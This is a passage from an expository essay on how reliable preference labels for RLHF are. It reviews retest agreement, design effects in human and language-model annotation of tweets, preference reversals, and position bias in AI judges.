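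*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* overlooks this difference. Its reward model predicted 72.8 percent of the "much better" judgments, which the paper describes as approaching the retest agreement of 73.9 percent. But that agreement converts to a $p$ of 0.85, so the model may still have room to improve by 12 points.

This calculation assumes that every comparison is equally settled. Under Converse's explanation, the limit is lower. If the annotator has a firm preference in 36 percent of comparisons and tosses a coin in the other 64 percent, her retest agreement is again 68 percent, since half of the coin tosses match. A perfect model would correctly predict all of the firm labels and half of the rest, which is also 68 percent. If some of her preferences are firmer than others without being completely settled, the limit lies between 68 and 80 percent. For the "much better" judgments, it lies between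 74 and 85 percent.

People seem to answer some comparisons in the memory study more consistently than others. The reward model predicted 88.8 percent of the labels on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, well above its average, though that quarter contains only about 73 pairs. The true limit for the whole set is therefore probably below 85 percent.

The two cases also differ in what a developer learns by asking again. If the annotator picks the response she prefers with probability 0.80, the majority of three independent judgments identifies it 90 percent of the time. If she is choosing at random, further judgments can only show that she has no preference.

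Memory would make these estimates too optimistic. Suppose she remembers and repeats her first answer in 20 percent of comparisons. Overall agreement of 68 percent then means that she gave the same answer in only 60 percent of the other comparisons, and $p$ falls to 0.72. Real changes of mind make the estimates too pessimistic, as does counting "about the same" as a change.

People disagree with one another as well as with themselves, which further limits how accurately a reward model trained on many people's labels can predict them. If the model predicts 75 percent of the labels in a preference dataset, a developer without retest data cannot tell whether the errors come from the model or from the labels.

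Retests could also help a developer set training margins. The agreement figures for "much better" and "slightly better" convert to Bradley–Terry score differences of 1.70 and 0.88, so the margin for "much better" would be about twice as large. These numbers come from only ten people and are too rough to use, and even precise ones would not measure how much an improvement matters.

### Steady totals from unsteady answers

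Training uses thousands of labels, so random errors can cancel out. Suppose annotators choose answers with headings over answers without them 55 percent of the time. An annotator asked twice would agree with herself on 50.5 percent of pairs, barely more than chance. But if a developer collects 2,000 such judgments and splits them randomly in half, both halves will show a majority for headings more than 99 percent of the time.

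To check split-half reliability, researchers estimate the same result separately from two random halves of the data and measure how closely the estimates match, with 1 as a perfect score. Nobody has to answer twice, so remembering an earlier answer can't inflate the score.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured split-half reliability in *LLMAdBench*, a study of where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's response. Annotators compared versions with the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The researchers divided their 258 conversations into random halves and estimated the popularity of the four positions in each half. For overall preference, reliability was 0.975 when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it did not.

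Individual answers were much harder to predict. Annotators could choose either version or a tie, and across all six questions, the best model correctly predicted 50.5 percent of answers with the label and 55.8 percent without it. An average can therefore be very stable even when a model predicts individual answers poorly. The annotators weren't necessarily inconsistent, because they may have disagreed with each other or had reasons that the model missed.

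The average was also easy to stabilize because the researchers estimated only four numbers in each condition, from 1,548 comparisons. A preference dataset covers thousands of topics. Annotators' taste for headings can be averaged over many pairs, but an unusual legal question may appear only once, and its one label may well be an answer the annotator would not repeat.

### Repeating the same error

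Individual answers can't be very accurate unless they are reliable, but reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy. An annotator who always picks the longer response has a retest agreement of 100 percent. If all her colleagues do the same, split-half reliability is also perfect, even though their choices measure length rather than quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) applies a similar caution to AI judges by checking their self-consistency against human ratings.

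In a less obvious example from the Swiss survey, people completed the choice tasks and then stated the most they would pay to reduce the risk throughout the country. The 137 people who answered this question after the tasks in both the first and third surveys gave an average of 103 francs at first and 95 two years later, which was not a significant difference. But in the third survey, half of the sample saw the question before the choice tasks, and their average was 157 francs.

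Brouwer and colleagues also found that the amounts people stated after the tasks tended to follow the price of the plan they had chosen in the last one. Because every retest used the same tasks in the same order, people met similar cues each time. The average may therefore have stayed stable partly because the questionnaire was repeated, and two years of consistent answers don't show whether 95 or 157 francs is closer to what people would really pay. A developer who shows annotators the same screen twice may likewise get consistent answers partly because of the screen, and has to change something about the task to measure that effect.

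## Experiments that change the labelling task and retrain the model

Survey researchers use split-sample experiments to measure the effect of a questionnaire's design. AI developers can also train a model on each group's answers and compare the models. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this with labels for abusive tweets in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of data collection methods on the annotations and on the models trained on them.

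### Why layout and order might matter

Survey respondents often satisfice, settling for a good enough answer instead of weighing every option. A respondent told to select all the options that apply may select one and move on. If answering yes brings up more questions, she may start answering no. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes similar behavior in annotators who checked labels that the researchers presented as an AI system's work. These annotators were less likely to correct a mistake if they also had to supply the right value.

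Respondents also get tired, so their later answers contain more errors. And each question affects how they see the next one. A rude remark may seem milder after a threat than after a birthday greeting. Psychologists call this a contrast effect.

All this is standard knowledge in survey research, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out in *Position* that few AI researchers have training in data collection.

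Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested whether annotators behave like survey respondents. They had 1,007 people label the same 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Some people chose among the three on one screen. Others answered two questions, but the second appeared only if the first had not settled the matter. Kern and colleagues give the percentages, and the last column here is the remainder:

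| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language only | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| "Hate speech?" first, and a yes ends the task | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| "Offensive?" first, and a no ends the task | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Annotators chose "hate speech" most often in the version of the task where that answer let them skip a question, and the same was true of "neither." This looks like satisficing, although the order of the questions could also have affected the answers.

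The order of the tweets also affected the labels. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a talk on the experiment, reports that annotators labeled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51 percent of the time after milder tweets, but only 33 percent after more hateful ones.

### Five versions, five models

Kern and colleagues used many more tweets and also trained models on the labels. In late 2022, they recruited 917 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. A tweet could be labeled as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people labeled each tweet in each version, which gave 44,900 annotations after a few corrupted ones were lost.

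| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

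The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. People may have selected one label and neglected the other, or seeing the labels side by side may have made them think too hard about the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues regret not adding a sixth version with the options in reverse order.

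In the other four versions, annotators generally applied a label less often when it came second. The largest gap was for offensive language in versions D and E, where annotators went through all the tweets again in the second round. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but the researchers did not test for it. In a later study that Beck summarizes, annotators became slightly less likely to apply either label as the task went on.

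Individual tweets also got different labels in different versions. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each version and measured agreement between versions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The screen did not cause all of the disagreement, because different people labeled the tweets in each version, and three other people using the same screen would also have disagreed with the first three. The researchers did not run any version twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from the screen.

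They trained separate models on each version's labels for 2,250 tweets, using BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They kept the other 750 tweets for testing and repeated the training ten times from different random starts. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on tweets with the label and tweets without it, so a model that guesses gets 50 percent.

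On test labels pooled from all five versions, the models scored between 77.2 percent (version A) and 80.2 percent (version C) for offensive language, and between 68.1 percent (version C) and 70.4 percent (version B) for hate speech. Version C gave the best model for offensive language and the worst for hate speech, and Kern and colleagues do not recommend any version over the rest.

Models did not do best on test labels from the version they were trained on, as they should have if each screen had affected the labels in its own way and the models had learned that effect. The choice of test labels often mattered more than the choice of training labels. For instance, models predicting offensive language scored lower on test labels from version D than on those from version E, whichever version they were trained on. A developer who tests a model on labels from a single screen may therefore get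 a score that reflects the screen as much as the model.

The models' predictions also agreed with each other more than the majority labels did. Agreement between the models was 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Some of the annotators' individual quirks probably canceled out in training.

The experiment gives clear evidence that the screen changes the labels and weaker evidence that it changes the model's performance. The labels varied by seven percentage points across screens, while the accuracy of the resulting models varied by two or three. The differences between training versions were even smaller on a measure that depends only on whether a model ranks labeled tweets above unlabeled ones. This would make sense if the screens mostly changed how bad a tweet had to seem before people labeled it, rather than which tweets they found worse.

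### The same tweets, labeled by language models

Developers increasingly have language models do this work, and a model doesn't get bored or try to save clicks. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They used 12 task designs, which combined three choices:

- The model gave both labels in one answer, with offensive language first or hate speech first, or gave each label in a separate answer.
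- The tweets came one at a time or in batches of six.
- The prompt asked for a confidence score or didn't.

The definitions stayed the same throughout. Each model labeled every tweet three times under each design, producing about 756,000 labels of each kind.

When a model repeated the same design, median agreement was 0.91 on a similar scale. When the design changed, median agreement between the same model's majority labels fell to 0.76. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.54. A developer who checks an AI annotator by rerunning it with the same design would conclude that it is reliable and miss the effect of the design. GPT-5.4 was the steadiest across designs, but its labels still changed for about 14 percent of the tweets.

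Asking for confidence scores changed the labels themselves, which matters for anyone who wants to use the scores as a safeguard. On average, it raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labeled hate speech by 1.0 point. The hate speech average is misleading because Llama 3.1 8B applied that label 12.3 points less often when asked for confidence, while the other six models applied it 0.9 points more often on average. Batching also raised label rates for some models and lowered them for others, so a correction that works for one model can make another's labels worse.

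The confidence scores couldn't be used to identify which labels a person would dispute. They matched fairly well how often the models agreed with their own other answers, but overestimated how often people would agree with the models.

### What a design effect of 76.7 means

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of all tweets are offensive and has a model label 3,000 of them. The usual margin of error covers only the uncertainty from which tweets she happened to sample. Reiter and colleagues estimated how much her answer would also depend on the run, the task design and the model. They call the uncertainty from the task design and the model "instrument uncertainty."

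They compared the shares from all 252 combinations of model, design and run, and used a statistical model to divide the variation among its sources. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and when sources are independent, their variances add up. The table expresses each variance as a multiple of the variance from drawing tweets at random:

| Source | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
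| Which tweets she drew | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Repeating the run | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Task design | 56.5 | 44.3 |
| Choice of model | 19.0 | 65.1 |
| Total | 76.7 | 110.6 |

The total is called the design effect in survey sampling. For offensive language, the variance is 76.7 times what the usual calculation gives, so the margin of error grows by the square root of that, from about ±1.5 to ±12.8 percentage points. The estimate is as uncertain as one from a random sample of 39 tweets. Labeling more tweets with the same model and design would not help, because the new labels would come from the same instrument.

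The figure of 76.7 therefore includes the effect of choosing among seven models. For a researcher who has already chosen a model, the design effect is 57.7. The task design row also includes differences in how the same design affects different models.

Both figures depend on which models and designs the researchers included. Including Llama 3.1 8B probably raises them. Batching lowered this model's share of offensive labels by 20 points, compared with an average of 3.5 points for the other models, and the model often gave conflicting labels even when nothing changed. Reiter and colleagues report agreement with and without Llama 3.1 8B, but give the design effects only with it.

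They also compared the models with the people in Kern and colleagues' experiment. People were never asked for their confidence, so the fair comparison uses only the six AI designs that left this question out. The share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across those designs and 3.3 across the five human versions. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. By this measure, the models were 1.4 and 1.9 times as sensitive to the design as people were, but the AI and human designs also differed, since no person saw tweets in batches of six.

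Putting both labels in one task lowered people's use of the offensive label by 6.0 points and raised the models' use of it by 2.7. Reiter and colleagues conclude that developers can't predict an AI annotator's reactions by testing people. They are probably right, but this example has a simpler explanation. People could select one label and ignore the other, whereas the prompt required the models to answer for both.

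### From tweets to pairs of responses

An annotator who labels a tweet has to decide where offensiveness begins, and much of the variation in these experiments could come from people changing that threshold. A pairwise comparison doesn't require a threshold, so an annotator whose screen makes her less willing to call anything offensive may still agree with everyone else about which of two tweets is worse. Reiter and colleagues similarly argue that when groups of tweets are all labelled with the same instrument, its effect on comparisons between groups largely cancels out, unless it affects some groups more than others. Comparisons of responses should therefore be less vulnerable to this problem than labels for tweets. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" reintroduces the problem, because annotators again have to decide where each grade begins.

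Other causes of annotation sensitivity may have a larger effect on preference data. A tweet takes seconds to read, while two long answers to a technical question can take many minutes, so satisficing saves an annotator much more effort. Survey researchers have also found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones, and which of two poems is better is clearly a matter of opinion.

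RLHF also adds a training step, in which a second model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. When a BERT model misjudges a tweet, the error affects only that tweet. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy could still produce noticeably different chatbots, so the small differences in accuracy between the BERT models give a developer little reassurance.

### Reward functions from different screens

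No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different methods of comparing language model responses, trained a reward model on each set of judgments, and compared the resulting models. *AIR* (2025) reports a similar experiment with AI annotators. It varies the annotator model and the scoring method, trains the same language model on 30,000 preference pairs each time, and compares the trained models on standard tests.

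In the closest experiment with people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*) taught participants a simple game of driving a vehicle across a grid. They lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, and the researchers used an RLHF method to infer the scoring rules from these choices. Because the researchers knew the rules, they could check which version of the task gave the better result.

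People can sensibly judge a path by the points it collects or by the quality of the decisions behind it. A path that picks up a coin while driving away from the destination collects more points than one that heads straight there and picks up nothing, but it reflects worse decisions. An RLHF method has to assume that people use one of these standards, and what it learns about their preferences will be wrong if they use the other.

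One test varied only the question each group saw. The first group saw the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" The second saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to make them count points, and the third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The outcomes question shifted choices toward counting points by a small but statistically significant amount, while the decision-making question had no significant effect. Even so, rules learned from answers to either reworded question led to near-perfect driving more often than rules learned from answers to the neutral one, provided the learning method assumed that people chose by the standard their question was meant to encourage.

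A developer would want to know this about a reward model, but the evidence is weak. Each group had nine people. The researchers judged the driving results from charts, without a significance test, and they got many results per group by dividing the same nine people's answers in different ways.

A larger test, with 124 people, changed what the screen displayed. One group saw how many points each path had collected, and another saw how far each path's decisions fell short of the best ones. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their choices moved clearly toward whichever measure they saw, and the learned rules usually improved. Developers can't copy this directly, because they would need to know the true scores before asking anyone to choose.

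Two other results are reasons not to assume that a better-designed instrument gives a better model. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to count points, those people's choices fitted that standard much more closely, but the rules learned from them produced worse driving than the rules learned from the untrained group. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what this kind of judgment can reveal about the rules. In a version of the game with an element of chance, they reworded the question to push people toward a third standard, judging a path by how it could be expected to turn out. The new question did not significantly move people toward that standard, but it significantly increased their attention to the quality of the decisions.

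The game also differs greatly from a chatbot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models concerns a single response instead of a series of moves, and that the standards they compared are largely the same in that case. Their wording is therefore unlikely to help anyone who collects comparisons of single responses, such as poems.

A developer could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by adding it to an ordinary round of data collection:

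1. Randomly divide the annotators into three groups that judge the same pairs of responses. Two groups use the usual screen, and the third uses a different one.
2. Train a reward model on each group's judgments, with the same settings and several random starts.
3. Give the reward models new prompts with several responses to each, and record which response each model scores highest.
4. Compare how often the models' top choices differ.

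The second group with the usual screen provides the baseline that the tweet experiment lacked. Suppose the reward models trained on the two usual-screen groups choose different responses for 20 percent of prompts. If the model from the new screen differs from them for 21 percent, the developer has little reason to worry about the screen. If it differs for 35 percent, the developer should look at the prompts where the choices differ and have people who saw neither screen judge the responses at length.

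## Experiments on how the preference question is put

A developer can ask annotators to choose between two responses, score each one separately, or say how much better one is. If people have firm preferences, their answers to all three questions should put the responses in the same order. Psychologists and economists began testing that assumption long before developers trained chatbots.

### Votes, first bids and gambles

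Yes/no questions usually produce higher values than open questions. In *A Test of the Equality of Closed-Ended and Open-Ended Contingent Valuations* (1993), Mary Jo Kealy and Robert Turner asked people both kinds of question about protecting Adirondack lakes from acid rain. The values inferred from yes/no answers were 1.4 to 2.5 times as high as the amounts people named themselves. For a candy bar, the two formats did not produce significantly different values.

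The first price people hear also pulls their later answers toward it, an effect called anchoring. Green, Jacowitz, Kahneman and McFadden (1998), in *Referendum Contingent Valuation, Anchoring, and Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum how much they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from small oil spills. Visitors who named an amount without first being given a price offered $64 on average. Others first said whether they would pay a stated price, then named the most they would pay. Their average was $20 when the stated price was $5 and $143 when it was $400.

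The most troubling result for economists came from gambles. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 people pairs like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

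In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, 173 people chose between a safe gamble and a long shot in each of several pairs, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Of these people, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. In those pairs, the gamble they preferred depended on whether they were choosing or setting a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds, whereas people choosing focus more on the odds.

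### Constructed preferences or flawed questions?

Many psychologists conclude that people often have no stored preference to report and instead construct one while answering. The question determines which features they notice. A request for a price draws attention to the dollar amounts, and a first bid suggests what answer would be sensible.

Economists have tended to reply that people do have preferences, but that some question formats give them little reason to express those preferences accurately or a poor means of doing so. The strategic incentives that Carson and Groves describe could explain the Adirondack result, since people have little to gain by misstating what a candy bar is worth to them. Familiarity could also explain it, because everyone knows roughly what a candy bar costs. People may also take a first bid of $400 as a sign that the bird program is expensive or unusually good.

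Neither a lack of incentives nor random error explains the reversals well. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the psychologists' finding. They paid people according to their decisions, and the reversals did not become rarer. Random mistakes should produce reversals in both directions, yet 144 of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 participants never reversed in the opposite direction to the usual one. The gambles were nearly equal in value, though, so people who construct a preference between them may still have a firm preference between options that differ more in value.

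### Scoring responses and choosing between them

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for a similar conflict in judgments of model responses. Thirteen annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the same responses in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into rankings, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied, and compared the combined verdict of three people under each format. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also did both tasks.

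| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagreed on 59.4 percent of pairs when people judged and 58 percent when GPT-3.5 did. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format rather than a reversal, because scores on a seven-point scale tie easily and a tie that becomes a narrow win counts as a disagreement. When both formats produced a winner, people picked the same one about two-thirds of the time.

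Unlike in the gambling experiment, different people also did the two tasks, so some of the disagreement is between people and not between formats. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the choice format by comparing a fourth annotator with the majority of three others. A match earned one point and a tie on only one side earned half a point, which gave 62.7 percent agreement. Under the same rule, the human verdicts from the two formats in the table agree 63.1 percent of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to lower agreement about as much as changing the annotator. There could still be a moderate format effect, because two verdicts from three people each should agree more often than one person and a majority do.

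They also had the two responses scored side by side. In 58 percent of 500 comparisons, these scores implied a different ranking than separate scores did. Seeing the other response may therefore matter as much as switching from scores to a choice, but neither format was retested, so it is hard to know how much of the 58 percent is noise.

Two reward models were then trained, one on GPT-3.5's scores and the other on its choices. For each of 553 new prompts, a small language model wrote 64 responses, and the response that each reward model scored highest was selected. People compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. When they did this by choosing between responses, the small model's responses won 33.9 percent of the time if selected at random, 39.2 percent if selected by the score-trained reward model, and 45.1 percent if selected by the choice-trained one. On this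 test, training on choices improved on random selection by 11.2 points, about twice the 5.3 points from training on scores.

When people scored the responses instead, the advantage disappeared. The score-trained model improved the win rate by 5.0 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a model does better when it is evaluated with the kind of feedback it was trained on. With 553 prompts, however, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the difference between the two models under scoring is too small to be meaningful. The models also learned from different amounts of data, with 46,500 comparisons for the choice-trained model and 24,600 scores for the score-trained one. The safer conclusion is that a developer who tests only with pairwise comparisons may see a large gain that people who judge one response at a time would hardly notice.

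### Points collected and decisions made

A conflict can also arise within one format, as in the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used. People can judge the game's paths by the points collected (partial return) or by the quality of the decisions (regret).

Partial return is the sum of the points collected along the path shown. Regret is the number of points the driver gave up by not making the best possible moves:

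$$\text{regret} = \text{best total from the start} - (\text{points so far} + \text{best total from here})$$

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. Each move costs 1 point, the only coin adds 1, and arrival adds 50. The best possible total is $50 - 5 = 45$. One path goes two moves straight toward the destination, and the other goes two moves away from it and picks up the coin:

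| | Points so far | Moves left | Best total from here | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | −2 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| Detour for the coin | −1 | 7 | 43 | 3 |

The detour is better by 1 point on partial return and worse by 3 on regret. If these differences are used in the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that people will choose the detour 73 percent of the time under partial return and 5 percent under regret. When someone sensibly picks the straight path, a method based on partial return will therefore infer something false about the scoring rules, perhaps that coins are worth less than they are.

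Participants' preferences already leaned toward regret before anyone tried to influence them. This conflicts with most RLHF methods for tasks that take many steps, which assume that preferences follow partial return.

A follow-up tested whether training people to use one standard carries over to a task with different rules. Thirty people, ten per group, first learned the driving game and then judged paths in a new game about a spaceship. Training people to count points shifted their choices in the new game, but training them to judge decisions did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Still, rules learned from the choices of either trained group led to near-perfect play more often than rules learned from the untrained group's choices.

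All these results come from unusually attentive people. In the experiment on wording, the researchers discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants because they failed comprehension or attention checks. Annotators who misunderstand a task may well respond to a new question differently than the remaining participants did.

### What annotators believe the AI can do

People who compare two paths may consider the driver's skill. An experienced driver can safely overtake a truck on a narrow road, but a learner should stay behind it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators similarly consider an AI system's abilities.

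In one experiment, participants were randomly assigned to watch a video of a self-driving car performing well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The instructions said the answers would help improve the car.

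People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash would favor cautious driving more about 65 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The analysis covers 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The video could have affected people's confidence, so this filter might have created part of the difference. Seeing a crash may also make people more worried about driving in general. The researchers point out that people who had seen the crash wrote less favorable comments about the car when asked which skills it should learn. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out a general worry about driving.

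Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should judge each option by what the system will realistically be able to do after training. They simulated a vehicle that crossed a grid near a cliff and sometimes moved at random, and varied how often the simulated annotator thought this happened. When half the vehicle's moves were random, labels based on an accurate belief led to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed perfect control. When the vehicle had perfect control, labels based on an accurate belief led to an average of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels that assumed 50 percent random moves. But with 10 percent random moves, labels that assumed perfect control led to a higher average score (3.1) than labels based on an accurate belief (1.5).

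The same issue arises with language models when a type of response is good only if the model can give it reliably. An annotator may prefer a response that gives a correct, exact medicine dose to one that tells the reader to ask a pharmacist. But if the trained model will often get doses wrong, rewarding exact doses could be a mistake. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing annotators a representative sample of the current model's behavior. A developer could manipulate the labels by showing only successes.

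### Which response comes first

To measure the effect of order, a researcher shows each pair of responses twice and swaps their positions the second time. An annotator who chooses at random will pick the first response shown both times for about 25 percent of pairs, and the second both times for about another 25 percent. An order effect appears as a gap between these two percentages.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, shown each pair of responses in both orders, picked the first position both times for 17 percent of pairs and the second both times for 6 percent. For crowdworkers, the paper reports only the larger of these two percentages, which was 20. Ordinary inconsistency could produce that figure without any order effect, so it is poor evidence that people favor either position. There is little controlled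 evidence on how people judge model responses, and researchers have mostly studied AI judges.

GPT-3.5 was very sensitive to order in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Its prompt allowed it to name only one of two responses, and the researchers recorded a tie if it changed its answer when they swapped them. Order therefore appears to have decided the winner in the 47.1 percent of pairs recorded as ties. Later results vary widely. In a 200-item test in *EduBench* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first response three to seven times as often as the second. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a task with five responses. Each position should win 20 percent of the time if order had no effect, and the actual shares ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 percent.

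As with the AI-labeled tweets, repeating the same question does not reveal whether the answer depends on how the question is put. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI judge that compared pairs of statements picked the same winner in 98.6 percent of 493 identical repetitions. When the order of the two statements was switched, it reversed its choice for 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in another. It favored the second position in the first study and had almost no overall preference for either position in the other, so a fixed correction for the judge would not have worked.

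Showing pairs in both orders, or in random order, stops position from systematically favoring one response, but it does not make the judge better at telling which response is better. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied the order in which an AI judge's possible scores were listed. Balancing that order detectably improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the most biased judges, and never reduced it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that position matters most when the responses are close in quality. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that responses had closer scores when the two formats disagreed about them.

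### Helpful or harmless

Instructions can change which response wins even when the two differ greatly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of comparison collected by the AI company Anthropic. Workers picked the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke bad behavior. The developers then trained the model to avoid the harmful responses. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did worse than chance at predicting the other.

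The conversations differed as well as the instructions, so this striking result is not a controlled test of the instructions. A better experiment would give the same pairs of responses to two random groups and ask one group which response is more helpful and the other which is less harmful. The wording of the material can also matter. In a 15-person survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), harm ratings for equivalent prompts differed by an average of 17.7 points out of 100, though the difference was significant for only one of the two pairs of prompts.

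Telling annotators how their answers will be used may also change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Economists would call this a response to consequentiality. A developer might want this effect in questions about harm but not in questions about which joke is funnier.

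### When two formats disagree

Some answers that seem to conflict are answers to different questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. Someone can consistently prefer the winning ticket when judging outcomes and prefer not to play when judging decisions. The researchers suggest that a method could learn more from both answers than from either alone. Judgments about which response is more helpful and which is less harmful can be combined in the same way, provided the developer decides how to trade helpfulness off against harm.

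That explanation doesn't work for Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, whose choices conflicted with their prices, because both answers are supposed to show which gamble a person would rather have. If the person constructed both answers on the spot, there may be no earlier preference that makes one of them right. A researcher can point out the conflict and ask which answer the person wants to withdraw. This gives the person all the relevant information, but it is another question in another format, which may also affect the answer.

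Developers can sometimes use the purpose of the data to decide whether raters should see model responses one at a time or side by side. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) shows why seeing two options together can change a judgment. People valued two used music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Those who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20), while those who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary for comparison, but anyone can see that a cover is torn.

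When two responses give different dates for the same battle, each looks plausible alone, but an annotator who sees both can tell that at least one is wrong. This favors pairwise comparison when the developer wants accuracy. Most users see only one response, however, so scoring each response separately may better predict whether users will be satisfied. A developer who wants accuracy can test both formats with golden questions, which have known answers, and keep the format that does better.

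Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose changing the question to fit the model instead. When people judge by a different rule from the one the training method assumes, changing the question may be easier than working out how each person answers the old one. A developer may also need a rule that makes training practical, even if people would not naturally follow it. The NOAA panel reasoned somewhat similarly when it recommended the vote at a fixed price, where a yes or no has a clear interpretation.

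Answers can fit a model perfectly and still be wrong. If a developer trained annotators always to choose the longer response, a model based on a preference for length would predict every choice. In the driving game, the researchers knew the true scoring rules, so they could see that training people to count points improved the fit but worsened the driving. Nobody has such rules for a letter of condolence. If the question tells annotators to ignore something they care about, such as what the reader will do next, better agreement with the model may just mean that the data no longer reflect that concern.

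Fitting the question to the model is reasonable when it clarifies what people should judge and the developer has some outside check on the result. If annotators are asked "Which response would leave this reader better informed?", they know what to compare but are not told which features to prefer. Listing the features the reward model already scores highly would also improve the fit, but the developer would learn little from the answers.

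## Analyses of what drives the choices: shortcuts and expressed attitudes

Two annotators can pick the same response for different reasons. One may have found a factual error in the rival response, while the other only liked the headings. Their labels are identical, so finding out the reasons requires other evidence.

Researchers can record the features of many options and use regression to estimate how strongly each feature is associated with being chosen. They can also ask people afterward why they answered that way, have them think aloud while answering, or time them. Each method can mislead if used alone. A regression picks up features that accompany a choice even if the people choosing didn't notice them. People asked for their reasons may give ones that only sound sensible, and talking through a decision may change it. A fast answer may mean someone didn't read the options, or that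 one option was plainly better.

### Thinking aloud about birds

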